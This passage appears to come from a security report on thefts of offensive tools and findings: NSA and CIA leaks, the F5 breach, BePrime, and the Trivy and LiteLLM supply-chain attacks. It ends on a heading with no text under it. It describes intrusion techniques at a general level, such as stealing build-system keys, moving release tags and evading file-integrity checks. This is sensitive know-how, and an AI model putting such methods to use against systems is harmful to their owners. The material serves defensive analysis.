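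The fix did not prevent this in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) because every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported Windows computers, according to Computing's *NHS could have avoided WannaCry simply by patching Windows 7*. NHS Digital, which ran the service's shared computer systems, had sent hospitals and other NHS organisations critical alerts in March and April telling them to install the update. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so, the National Audit Office found. The attack disrupted at least 34 per cent of the trusts that run English hospitals and other services. An estimated 19,000 or more appointments were cancelled in a week, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care, according to the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator.

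On 27 June, 105 days after the fix, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, destructive malware that reached its first victims through the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya also collected passwords from each infected computer and used them to log in to others, so a company that had patched all but one of its computers could still lose nearly all of them.

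### What the attacks cost

The estimates differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | WannaCry, worldwide | Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | WannaCry, worldwide | Other groups |
| £92 million | WannaCry, the NHS, including £73 million to restore data and systems | The British health department |
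| Almost £6 million | WannaCry, English hospitals, lost activity | Imperial College London |

The worldwide figures come from CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion*, and Cyence's figure was a prediction of potential costs. Computer Weekly reported the health department's figure, which the department called rough. Alford's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* described Imperial's study, which counted 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments, including 139 for patients with suspected cancer. The larger British estimate is about 15 times the smaller, but most of it is for computer repairs. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at billions of dollars each.

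The NSA was only partly responsible for the damage. The attackers wrote the destructive parts themselves, and NotPetya would have spread to some extent without EternalBlue, but the exploit made both attacks much worse.

Microsoft's Brad Smith compared the leak to the American military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen, Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison is fair about the danger, but the theft of an exploit is harder to notice because the thief takes only a copy. Unlike a stolen missile, a stolen exploit can also be made useless against everyone who installs the software maker's update. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue before Microsoft's update existed, even careful organisations would have been vulnerable.

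### Spies who already had the tools

At least two other hacking groups were using versions of the tools before they were published. The first evidence came in 2019, when the American security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye* that a spying group of that name had used a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor, on 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers appeared and over a year before they released DoublePulsar. The target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Researchers have linked Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

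Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit tool, Bemstour, which combined two Windows flaws that were zero-days at the time. Two of the NSA's leaked exploits used one of these flaws. Buckeye had found a different method for the rest of the attack, using the other flaw, which Microsoft did not fix until March 2019.

Symantec thought Buckeye had probably rebuilt the tools from network traffic it had recorded, perhaps while the NSA was attacking it. Such an exploit reaches its target over the network, so anybody recording the traffic gets a copy. Buckeye's DoublePulsar supported newer versions of Windows than the leaked one and had an extra layer of disguise that the original developers may have added, which suggests that it came from a later NSA operation. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the NSA's program for managing such tools, so it probably had only a few of the NSA's tools.

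Symantec considered two other explanations, a badly secured NSA server and a rogue insider, but found less technical support for them. It acknowledged that nobody knew for certain how Buckeye got the tools. The evidence that Buckeye had them early is much stronger, because Symantec had records of the attacks. In its announcement, which Scoop reprinted as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, the company said it had never before seen a group recover unknown exploits used against it and attack others with them.

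Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone was still using its exploit tool and backdoor in September 2018. Symantec did not know whether that was Buckeye or another group that Buckeye had given the tools to.

Itkin and Cohen found the other case in 2021 while studying an exploit they named Jian, which Microsoft had attributed to the Chinese group APT31. Jian let someone who already had access to a Windows computer take full control of it. Lockheed Martin's security team had caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, so the target was probably American. When the researchers searched for other files containing an unusual table from Jian, they found files from the Shadow Brokers' April release. One was an NSA exploit called EpMe, which dated from 2013 and used the same flaw.

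Two teams sometimes find the same flaw independently. To test whether that had happened here, Itkin and Cohen rebuilt EpMe and changed arbitrary details, such as the name of a window, the number of a print job and a pair of East Asian characters. The exploit still worked, so the original details were unnecessary, yet Jian had exactly the same ones. Speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean said the characters made no sense together. Both teams could have copied from a third source, but the researchers found no trace of one and thought it unlikely.

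They then had to work out who had copied whom. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in the NSA's version, EpMe, which shared parts with another NSA exploit that did work on Windows 2000. The window's name, "h", also appeared in NSA exploits going back to 2008. Jian's programmers seem to have copied something they did not fully understand, because they renumbered some settings in a way that introduced an error, and a note in their code wrongly described the flaw as an overflow.

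Timestamps in the files suggest that APT31 built its copy in October 2014. Programmers can falsify timestamps, but the copy cannot have come from the April release, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in March 2017 after Lockheed reported it. APT31 also seems to have had the NSA's original files, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions. The group could have captured them during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, found them on another victim's network that it was also watching, or stolen them from the NSA's servers. The researchers could not tell which.

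Neither case contradicts what officials told Reuters about the NSA's sensors, because that account concerned the tools released in August 2016, and both cases involved Windows tools. But Buckeye attacked an institution in Belgium, an American ally, three years before Symantec published its findings. Because an attack can go unreported for years, FireEye's later statement that it had seen no use of its stolen tools does not rule out their use.

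### The CIA's Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. It called the collection Vault 7. According to TechTarget, the first release contained nearly 9,000 documents and files about hacking tools and previously undisclosed flaws in Windows, iOS and Android.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. It concluded that an employee had copied the material in spring 2016. The network that held the tools did not record users' activity, so the reviewers could only estimate the amount, at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

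The reviewers called day-to-day security at the centre "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, so even a good log might not have shown who had done what. The centre had not separated most of its sensitive tools, so people could reach ones they were not working on. It had no effective controls on removable drives and kept old material available indefinitely. The programmers had concentrated on building weapons and had not prepared measures to limit the harm if the tools got out.

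The network met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA watched its ordinary office computers more closely than the ones that held its hacking tools, because people running secret operations had argued that they needed systems of their own. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had stolen the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

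A folder called Gold, which held the finished versions of the tools, had better protection than the rest of the network. The reviewers believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, because WikiLeaks had published older versions when the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to use, and because the folder's size made it harder to copy. If they were right, ordinary access controls protected the most valuable files from a thief who was already inside the network.

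The review is unusually credible because the CIA wrote it for its own managers and had no reason to exaggerate its failings. The public knows of it only because Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted copy in 2020. Wyden argued in the accompanying letter that such practices did not appear limited to one part of the intelligence community.

### Comparison with FireEye

| | FireEye | NSA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
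| Zero-days among the lost tools | None, according to FireEye | Several, including EternalBlue | Some, according to TechTarget |
| Warning to defenders | Detection rules and a list of 16 flaws, published with the announcement | A private warning to Microsoft before the April release, but none to the firewall makers before August 2016 | No countermeasures prepared in advance |
| Time to disclosure | About two weeks after finding the intruders | About three years after the operative's reported mistake, when the Shadow Brokers published the tools | About a year after the theft, when WikiLeaks announced it |

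FireEye does better on every row, partly because it had less to lose by giving a warning. Its testers already had little further use for the stolen tools, whereas the NSA could keep using its firewall exploits until the makers learned of the flaws, so it would have lost a source of intelligence by warning them. The agencies' work also depended on secrecy, and they had no customers to reassure.

The two agencies' losses are not enough to show that governments lose tools more often than companies do. Outsiders know about these losses because somebody published the material, and thefts that private firms never noticed would be missing from any comparison. The cases do show that an agency with government secrecy and staff vetting can still have shared passwords and missing logs, so an AI developer should not prefer government testers for their secrecy and vetting alone.

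### What applies to a private tester

Almost all of the CIA reviewers' criticisms could apply to a private red team, whose staff are also skilled programmers in a hurry who like to share their work. The firm can give each tester a separate login, limit access to the clients that tester is working for, record downloads and delete old files. These measures would help against both dishonest employees and outside hackers. The firm can also write a detection rule for each tool as it builds the tool, rather than after a theft.

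The copied exploits suggest that a private firm could lose its tools by using them, a risk that is easy to overlook. When a tester uses a tool on a client's network, a spy who is already there can record the traces it leaves. APT31 may have got EpMe this way. Clients worth spying on are also the kind that hire good red teams, so the spy might learn both the tester's tools and the route the tester found. A firm could reduce this risk by checking for other intruders before an exercise and by keeping its best tools for cases that need them.

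The argument over whether to keep flaws secret matters much less to private red teams, which have no intelligence mission that would justify keeping a zero-day for five years. A theft from a private firm is therefore unlikely to cause another WannaCry.

A stolen test report poses a different danger, because the weaknesses it describes may exist only at one client, which has to repair them itself. EternalBlue worked against any computer without the update, and one company could write that update for all of them. Even with a free fix, critical alerts and two months, many NHS organisations did not act in time.

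## F5 and the theft of a list of unfixed flaws

F5, a Seattle technology company that sells network equipment, lost material for making exploits rather than finished exploits like those the NSA lost. The material included its engineers' notes on flaws in F5's own product that they had not yet fixed. A thief could use such notes in much the same way as a red team's findings.

### What BIG-IP does

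F5's main product, BIG-IP, is a range of devices and programs that sit between an organisation's servers and their users. If a bank runs its website on 20 servers, for example, a customer's browser connects to a BIG-IP device, which passes the request to a server with spare capacity and returns the answer. The device usually decrypts the traffic to check it for attacks, so it holds the secret keys that prove the website is the bank's. An optional module, Access Policy Manager (APM), controls who can reach the bank's internal applications and networks.

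A device with this job has to accept connections from strangers and reach the servers behind it, which makes it a good place to start an attack. An attacker who controls it could read the passwords and keys stored on it, move on to other systems, copy data and keep a way back in, according to *Confirmed compromise of F5 network*, an alert from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The bank might not notice, because ordinary security software seldom runs on such devices. F5 began offering CrowdStrike's detection software for BIG-IP only after the breach.

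F5's customers run much the same software, so a flaw in it can give attackers access to many networks. Cassidy (2025), the chairman of the US Senate's health committee, wrote to F5 that 85 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use its products, a figure he took from F5's website. In its *Threat Brief*, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, counted over 600,000 hosts behind BIG-IP devices exposed to the internet.

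### What the intruders took

F5 learned of the intruders on 9 August 2025 and announced the breach on 15 October. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" had long-term access to some of its systems, including those where engineers develop BIG-IP and keep technical notes. The intruders copied files containing parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was working on.

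F5 did not say how many flaws the files covered or in what detail. An engineer's note on a flaw normally includes the faulty component and the input that makes it fail, because whoever repairs the flaw has to reproduce the failure. An exploit writer needs the same information.

Some files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, described most of this material in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) as internal notes about dealings with customers, which could include troubleshooting and bug-fix information. F5 found no evidence that the intruders had reached its customer-records, finance or support-case systems. Like FireEye's assurance in 2020, this statement covered only the main systems that held customer data, and F5's intruders had found some customer data in the engineers' notes.

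F5 did not say when the intruders first got in. Cassidy's letter cited a Bloomberg report that they had been inside since 2023. If so, they may have been able for a year or more to read notes on new flaws as engineers wrote them, and to use each flaw before F5 fixed it. Burger wrote that F5's security controls had been "uneven".

The intruders could also have planted a backdoor in F5's product, as the SVR did at SolarWinds. F5 hired the security firms NCC Group and IOActive to check its code and the process that turns it into finished software. NCC Group assigned 76 consultants, who worked a combined 551 days, though F5 supplied the material and chose which parts of the process counted as critical. According to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*, NCC Group found no backdoors or malicious code, and neither firm found a critical flaw in the source code.

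### Sixty-seven days before the announcement

American rules normally require a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Justice Department can allow a delay if disclosure would pose "a substantial risk to national security or public safety", as quoted by CyberScoop. It did so for F5 on 12 September 2025, 34 days after the company learned of the breach. F5 filed its notice 33 days later.

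F5's filing does not explain the risk, but a vendor in its position has good reasons to wait. An early announcement would have given the intruders a reason to use the stolen flaws before customers had patches to install, and other attackers a reason to look for the same flaws.

Customers could have taken other precautions, however. Administrators change the settings of BIG-IP devices through a management interface, which some customers had left reachable from the internet. A customer warned in August could have blocked that access and watched the device more closely. The thieves already had the notes, so F5's silence mainly kept customers and other attackers from learning about the flaws. Outsiders can't easily judge whether F5 needed all 67 days. It released the fixes in its regular quarterly updates, so they may have been ready earlier, or F5 may have worked on them until the last day.

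The wait also led to a legal dispute. The law firm Hagens Berman is looking into when F5 decided the breach was material, which would show whether it should have reported before the Justice Department stepped in. Shareholders allege in a lawsuit that F5 kept advertising "best-in-class" security after it knew of the breach, according to Levi & Korsinsky's *Cybersecurity Breach Practices at Center of F5, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). These are accusations by lawyers looking for clients. The commercial damage is clearer, since F5 lowered its revenue growth forecast for the following year to between 0 and 4 per cent.

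### The emergency directive

CISA issued an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies on the day of F5's announcement. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), from the security team of France's academic network, reproduces the full text. Agencies had to find all their BIG-IP products immediately, report any management interface exposed to the internet, and disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported. CISA also set four deadlines:

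| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Update BIG-IP's main software and several related products |
| 29 October 2025 | Send CISA a summary of the F5 products on their networks |
| 31 October 2025 | Update their remaining F5 devices |
| 3 December 2025 | Send CISA a detailed inventory |

Agencies also had to install every later F5 update within a week. They could keep to their usual update schedule for a device if they had already put its management interface on a separate network and allowed access only through one guarded computer. But the flaw that attackers are known to have exploited was in the part of BIG-IP that handles ordinary traffic, so isolating the management interface would not have protected an agency that waited to update.

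The government also asked cloud companies that serve federal agencies to act by 22 October. FedRAMP, the programme that approves those companies, told agencies in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) to assume that a provider was unaffected if it did not reply. This saved paperwork, but agencies would also have assumed that an affected company was safe if it ignored the request.

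Burger reported 24,000 downloads of the patched software in the first week and more than 200 custom versions for particular customers. Many customers evidently acted quickly, though downloading the software does not mean they installed it.

### The reported link to China

F5 did not name the state behind the breach. CISA declined to name its suspect, which AFCEA, an association for military and intelligence communications staff, called unusual. According to TechInformed, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter and reported that American officials suspected a China-based campaign against infrastructure providers. The security company Rapid7 noted that other reports linked the breach to a backdoor called Brickstorm.

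Later accounts often left out the word "suspected". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that investigators had attributed the intrusion to a Chinese espionage group. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) described the attackers as linked to China and added that they may have put Brickstorm on F5 customers' systems. But in September 2026, SC Media's *F5 patches critical zero-day flaw exploited in BIG-IP APM* still treated the intruders as publicly unidentified. China is a plausible suspect, but outsiders can examine much less evidence than they could for the SVR's breach of FireEye.

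### Whether anyone used the stolen information

On 22 October 2025 Burger wrote that F5 had seen nobody exploit the stolen flaws and had not found the information for sale or shared online. Five months later attackers were exploiting a flaw that F5 had patched on the day it announced the breach.

F5 originally described this flaw, CVE-2025-53521, as a way to crash APM and scored it 7.5 out of 10. In March 2026 it raised the score to 9.8 because attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on the device without logging in. GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws, lists it as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and the excess spills into the memory next to it. Random data usually crashes the program, but carefully chosen data can make it run the attacker's instructions. A developer who sees only the crash may therefore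 underestimate the flaw.

Beazley Security concluded that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". That is consistent with the timing and with Burger's statement that the October updates fixed high-severity flaws described in the stolen information, since a score of 7.5 counts as high. But F5 did not identify those flaws, so CVE-2025-53521 may not have been among them.

The attackers may not have needed the stolen notes either. Once F5 published the repaired software, anyone could compare it with the old version and work out the flaw. The date of the first attack would help show whether they used the notes, because an attack before 15 October 2025 would point strongly to the thieves, whereas anyone could have carried out one in February 2026. According to Help Net Security, F5 said only that it had discovered the exploitation in March.

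Records on the compromised devices may not show the date, because the attackers hid well. F5 found that they ran their remote-control programs in the device's memory and tampered with the tool that checks whether system files have changed. It warned customers that their backups might contain malware, and advised those unsure when an attacker had got in to rebuild their settings from scratch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Immediate Patching of F5 BIG-IP Bug*. Researchers at Sophos later analysed malware that they thought attackers had probably installed through this flaw. The malware can survive an upgrade of BIG-IP, according to Ankura (2026), a consulting firm. A customer compromised before installing the October patch could therefore have remained compromised afterwards.

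In September 2026 attackers exploited a zero-day in F5's BIG-IP APM, CVE-2026-94127. The flaw affected devices that issue the tokens applications use to prove they are allowed to connect. Some of the repaired versions F5 released in October 2025 also had it. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported that neither F5's nor CISA's record identified the attackers or the victims.

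CISA had warned in its directive that the thieves could search the stolen source code for zero-days by reading it and by running the software to see how it behaves. The September attack would fit that warning, but independent researchers also find serious flaws in BIG-IP. On 18 November 2026 F5 disclosed another six critical flaws. A researcher at the security company watchTowr found four of them and F5 found the other two, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Warns 6 Critical BIG-IP Flaws Can Crash Traffic in Specific Setups* (2026). F5 had no reports that anyone had exploited them.

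The public evidence shows that attackers used one flaw that may have been in the stolen notes and another that they could have found in the stolen code, but it does not connect either attack to the thieves. If the thieves did use the information, they may have used it against a few chosen targets, as the SolarWinds intruders did, and those attacks may never become public.

### The list compared with a red team's findings

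A vendor's list of unfixed flaws, like a red team's report, saves a thief from having to search for flaws. NCC Group's consultants spent 551 working days on F5's material without finding a critical flaw, which gives some idea of how much work the search can take. At least two of the flaws F5 later rated critical were already in software its customers were running, though perhaps not in the parts NCC Group examined. A thief with the engineers' notes could have started with flaws F5 had already confirmed.

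The thief may also take a minor flaw on the list more seriously than F5 did. F5 was going to repair the flaw anyway, so it had little reason to spend weeks finding out whether an attacker could do more with it than cause a crash. A spy would have good reason to spend that time. Red-team reports also rank weaknesses by severity, and clients tend to repair the worst first, so a weakness the testers underrated could stay open the longest.

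Like a test report, the list keeps some value until the last owner installs the patches. In September 2026, eleven months after F5's patch, Ankura reported 795 devices on the internet that were still vulnerable to CVE-2025-53521. Some devices will never get a patch because the maker no longer supports them. CISA (2026) warned jointly with the FBI and the NCSC that state attackers exploit such equipment. The stolen source code may stay useful for longer than the list, because F5 can only fix flaws that somebody has found.

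The main difference is how many organisations share the weakness. F5's flaws, like the one EternalBlue used, put thousands of organisations at risk at once, but one company could fix them for everyone, and CISA could give every civilian agency the same deadline. A red team's client has to make most of the repairs itself, without the pressure of a public announcement.

A red team's report also records which flaws can be exploited with the client's settings and the route from there further into the network, which F5's list did not. CVE-2025-53521 works only on a device with an APM access policy, the September zero-day only on one that issues tokens, and each of the six November flaws only with a particular setting. A thief with the list would still have to find out which customers had those settings.

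F5's engineers had noted such details for the small percentage of customers whose information the intruders copied. Those customers came closest to having a test report stolen. F5's patches could fix the flaws in their devices, but the thieves would still know how those customers had set up their networks.

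## BePrime's leaked test reports and Trivy's access to its users

In April 2026 a Mexican journalist reported that an intruder had broken into BePrime, a security firm in Monterrey, and stolen complete penetration-test reports on its clients. BePrime disputes this. A few weeks earlier, hackers had planted malicious code in Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws, and used it to collect passwords and keys from companies that ran the program.

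Criminals, not spies, seem to be responsible in both cases. BePrime's intruder posted on a cybercrime forum. In August 2026 Australian police charged two men as members of TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy attack. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the police called the group a "highly organised syndicate" that also laundered money. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido thought the group was less organised than the police did, but he did not think it was a state attacker either. *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes his view that its members were not especially sophisticated but were quick to use other people's published exploits and ideas.

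### What BePrime may have lost

BePrime sells security and networking services to large Mexican companies. Vanguardia's *Alerta por presunto hackeo* (2026) cites journalist Ignacio Gómez Villaseñor's report that an intruder entered through administrator accounts without two-factor authentication, then copied and published 12.6 gigabytes of data. The data supposedly included test reports on each client's weaknesses, plaintext passwords and financial records. Gómez Villaseñor listed the energy company Iberdrola, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and Alsea, which runs Starbucks and Domino's outlets, among the affected clients. Neither BePrime nor the clients had commented at that point.

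He also reported that the intruder had taken keys for Cisco Meraki equipment. Administrators manage Meraki routers, switches and cameras through a Cisco website, so a supplier can look after many clients' networks without visiting them. A key lets a program do whatever the administrator who created it can do through that website. The stolen keys reportedly gave control of 1,858 network devices and a view of more than 2,600 machines connected to them. Anyone with that control could open a path into a client's network from the internet or shut the network down.

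BePrime used its legal right of reply to answer the newspaper. Vanguardia's *Be Prime responde al incidente de ciberseguridad con firma internacional* (2026) contains the full statement.

| Reported claim | BePrime's reply |
|---|---|
| The intruder took 12.6 GB and controlled 1,858 devices | The figures came from third parties, and its unfinished investigation had not produced matching ones |
| The intruder watched BePrime's and clients' cameras live | The intruder saw only some stored recordings from BePrime's own offices |
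| The data included test reports on clients | The intruder wrote the document in circulation after the break-in, to record how it was done |
| Administrators had no two-factor check | This was true before the incident, and the firm has since required one for all access |
| The data included readable passwords | No direct answer, though the firm said it had replaced all its keys and credentials |

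BePrime admitted that somebody had used stolen administrator credentials and that its accounts had lacked a basic protection. Nobody appears to have independently confirmed the number of devices. BeyondMachines' *BePrime Cybersecurity Breach Exposes Client Pentest Reports and Network Infrastructure* repeated the figures without new evidence. It also reported that BePrime planned legal action against journalists and media outlets over their coverage, and that threat may have discouraged others from investigating.

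The firm's explanation of the test report is plausible, because an intruder's write-up of a break-in can look much like a tester's. But BePrime was discussing one document, while the journalist had described reports on several clients, and it did not deny that the stolen data contained such reports. Its statement that it had no evidence of harm to operations covered only current clients. It also complained that the published list included companies it no longer served, but those companies' old test reports could still have been in its files.

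If the published data did include client reports, any criminal could have read them. Publication would at least have warned the clients, whereas a spy would probably have kept the theft secret. Clients could replace a Meraki key in minutes, but each would still have had to fix the weaknesses its report described. No published account mentions a later attack on a client.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

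Many software projects automatically run Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security, in their build systems, which test each change to a program, package the result and publish it. These systems download Trivy and let it examine whatever it finds, so it could be a way into them without Aqua needing an account there.

On 19 March 2026 TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The group also attacked trivy-action, a ready-made step that GitHub projects can add to their builds. Each version of the step has a label, called a tag, which anyone who controls trivy-action can move to different code. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group used an Aqua service account to alter 75 of the 76 tags. A project that had chosen an older version by its tag could therefore still have run the malicious code.

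One of the projects that ran the malicious Trivy was LiteLLM, a free program that lets a company's software use more than 100 AI models through one connection. A company that uses it typically gives it the keys to its accounts with AI providers. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explained in *Security Townhall Updates* how the scanner could take the project's own keys. They wrote that every stage of the build ran in one shared environment, where the keys for publishing releases were stored as environment variables, named values that any program in that environment can read. The keys were also long-lived, so a thief could use them days later. The build did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could pick up a new one without anybody deciding to install it.

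The malicious scanner read the keys, including the one for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which developers install Python programs. On 24 March, five days after the Trivy release, TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub was unchanged, as SolarWinds' had been, but TeamPCP bypassed the build process instead of tampering with it.

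The malicious versions searched for passwords, cloud keys and database logins, encrypted what they found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address unrelated to LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran its official proxy software were safe because that package specified exact versions of its components.

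A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. The startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. A developer whose machine froze traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. PyPI blocked the two versions about 40 minutes after the first appeared, but they might have stayed up much longer without the mistake.

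Any program in LiteLLM's build could have read the same keys, but a vulnerability scanner is an especially good one to tamper with. Users expect it to read widely because it has to examine a project's files, and careful projects run it on every change, as security advice encourages. According to Xakep's *В Австралии арестовали двух участников хак-группы TeamPCP* (2026), TeamPCP also used data it had stolen through Trivy to attack KICS, a scanner made by the security company Checkmarx. LiteLLM later reduced the risk by running its security scans separately from the stage that publishes releases.

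### The 153-gigabyte archive

In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock announced that it had obtained 433,909 files, totaling 153 gigabytes, stolen through LiteLLM. In Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), Hudson Rock attributed 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Its screenshots showed keys for cloud accounts, Salesforce, Slack and AI providers. Build systems probably account for much of the data, since thousands of them can automatically install the newest version of a program within 40 minutes.

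CloudSEK, another security company, separately counted close to 2,500 organisations in about 434,000 stolen files. It stressed that these organisations were exposed, meaning their secrets were in the data, but were not confirmed to have been breached. Some press accounts mistook the files for 434,000 compromised build systems, but one system can leave a file each time it runs.

Even the exposure count is approximate. One file contained a SiriusXM employee's email address, but its server names pointed to a subsidiary, AdsWizz. Many other files contained passwords that looked usable but nothing to identify their owner, so some organisations may be exposed without appearing on any list. The Australian police, who were still examining seized data, estimated that TeamPCP's whole campaign had hit more than 1,000 organisations and taken more than 500,000 credentials.

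Replacing the stolen secrets would have made them worthless, but some organisations did not replace theirs. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that one of the biggest American technology companies had told him it had replaced everything. Its policy for reporting flaws allowed outsiders to try credentials, so about five months after the theft he tried all of the company's credentials in the data, and almost every one worked. Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, said that the archive was not circulating widely, which gave companies time to act. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that Hudson Rock had released the archive, but Gal was in a better position to know.

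The SVR followed up very few of the networks that the SolarWinds update had opened to it, whereas the criminal group TeamPCP's code collected secrets from every machine that ran it, which the group could sort through afterwards. Ordinary companies that no intelligence service would bother with were therefore as exposed as defence contractors. Stealing indiscriminately also makes criminals easier to catch. In this case, 40 minutes of theft froze a computer and led to a public warning and, within weeks, a police investigation.

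### AI companies among the victims

TeamPCP's reported victims include OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Both have confirmed intrusions, but through a different attack. In May 2026, malicious versions of TanStack, a set of free components for building websites, stole credentials from developers' machines. OpenAI said the attack affected two employees' devices and led to unauthorised access to a limited set of its internal code repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). Mistral said its intrusion involved a developer's device. Neither company mentioned model weights in its statement.

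Mercor, which recruits specialists to help AI developers train their models, has said that the March compromise of LiteLLM affected it. Nvidia and Microsoft are also on Hudson Rock's list, but only as exposed. The distinction matters especially for AI companies, because a thief with a key to an AI provider's service can run models at the victim's expense, while a key to the company's own cloud storage might give access to much more.

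### LiteLLM's second compromise

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, this time through the project's own release system and without a poisoned scanner. The project had accidentally published the master key to an experimental tool in May. Staff noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. Jensen and Wang (2026) traced the later steps in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 10 October the attackers used the key to enter the tool, where they found a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. They used the token to plant code in the build system that stole two engineers' tokens.

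A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attackers triggered a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the attackers could have turned off the original rule anyway with the owner's token, though this might have been easier to notice.

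The company at first suspected a recently fixed software flaw, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026). The malware also searched for login files for the AI coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. The cloud-security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use.

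LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that the protections it added after March had not prevented the October attack. Separating the scanner from the publishing keys was still sensible, but it could not stop someone who held the owner's token.

### A departed employee's account at CrowdSec

CrowdSec, a French security company, let an employee who had just left keep his GitHub access to finish some work. His laptop had been compromised in the TanStack attack, and on 22 May 2026 somebody used a token from his account to copy about 170 of CrowdSec's private repositories. The company removed the account three days later without noticing the theft, and learned of it only after the code appeared on a forum on 16 September.

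CrowdSec's users share reports of attacks and receive a list of internet addresses to block. The stolen code included the method for deciding which addresses to list and its thresholds, such as the number of reports required. An attacker who knows the thresholds can try to stay below them. CrowdSec said it could change them, as it often does, and that tricking the list into blocking a harmless address would still be very expensive. The only usable credential it found in the code let its holder send messages to one notification channel. Someone had tried it in August, a month before the code became public, so at least one person had already searched the files for further access.

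The company saw no suspicious activity in its cloud systems, which it attributed to having already closed the former employee's other accounts. The breach also exposed the email addresses of 83 users and the details of 51 potential investors.

### The device check at ReliaQuest

ReliaQuest, an American security company, had the two-factor check that BePrime lacked, but one of its employees approved the intruder's login. On 22 August 2026, members of the criminal group ShinyHunters phoned several employees, posing as the company's security team and using a real colleague's name. They directed the employees to a fake login page at reliaquest.claims. One employee entered a password and approved the login request on their phone, according to Xakep (2026).

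The intruders could then see the employee's Okta dashboard, a page of links to the company's applications. They had a stolen password and an approved prompt, but the system blocked them from opening the applications because they were not using a trusted device. ReliaQuest ended the session, cancelled the password and reset the employee's tokens.

ReliaQuest said the intruders had reached no internal systems or customer data. ShinyHunters published screenshots of the dashboard to embarrass the company, whose researchers had recently posted about the group's use of such web addresses, but told the news site BleepingComputer that it had got no further. This makes ReliaQuest's account unusually credible, because an extortion group had every reason to claim more.

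## Private testers inside AI developers, SpecterOps and Irregular

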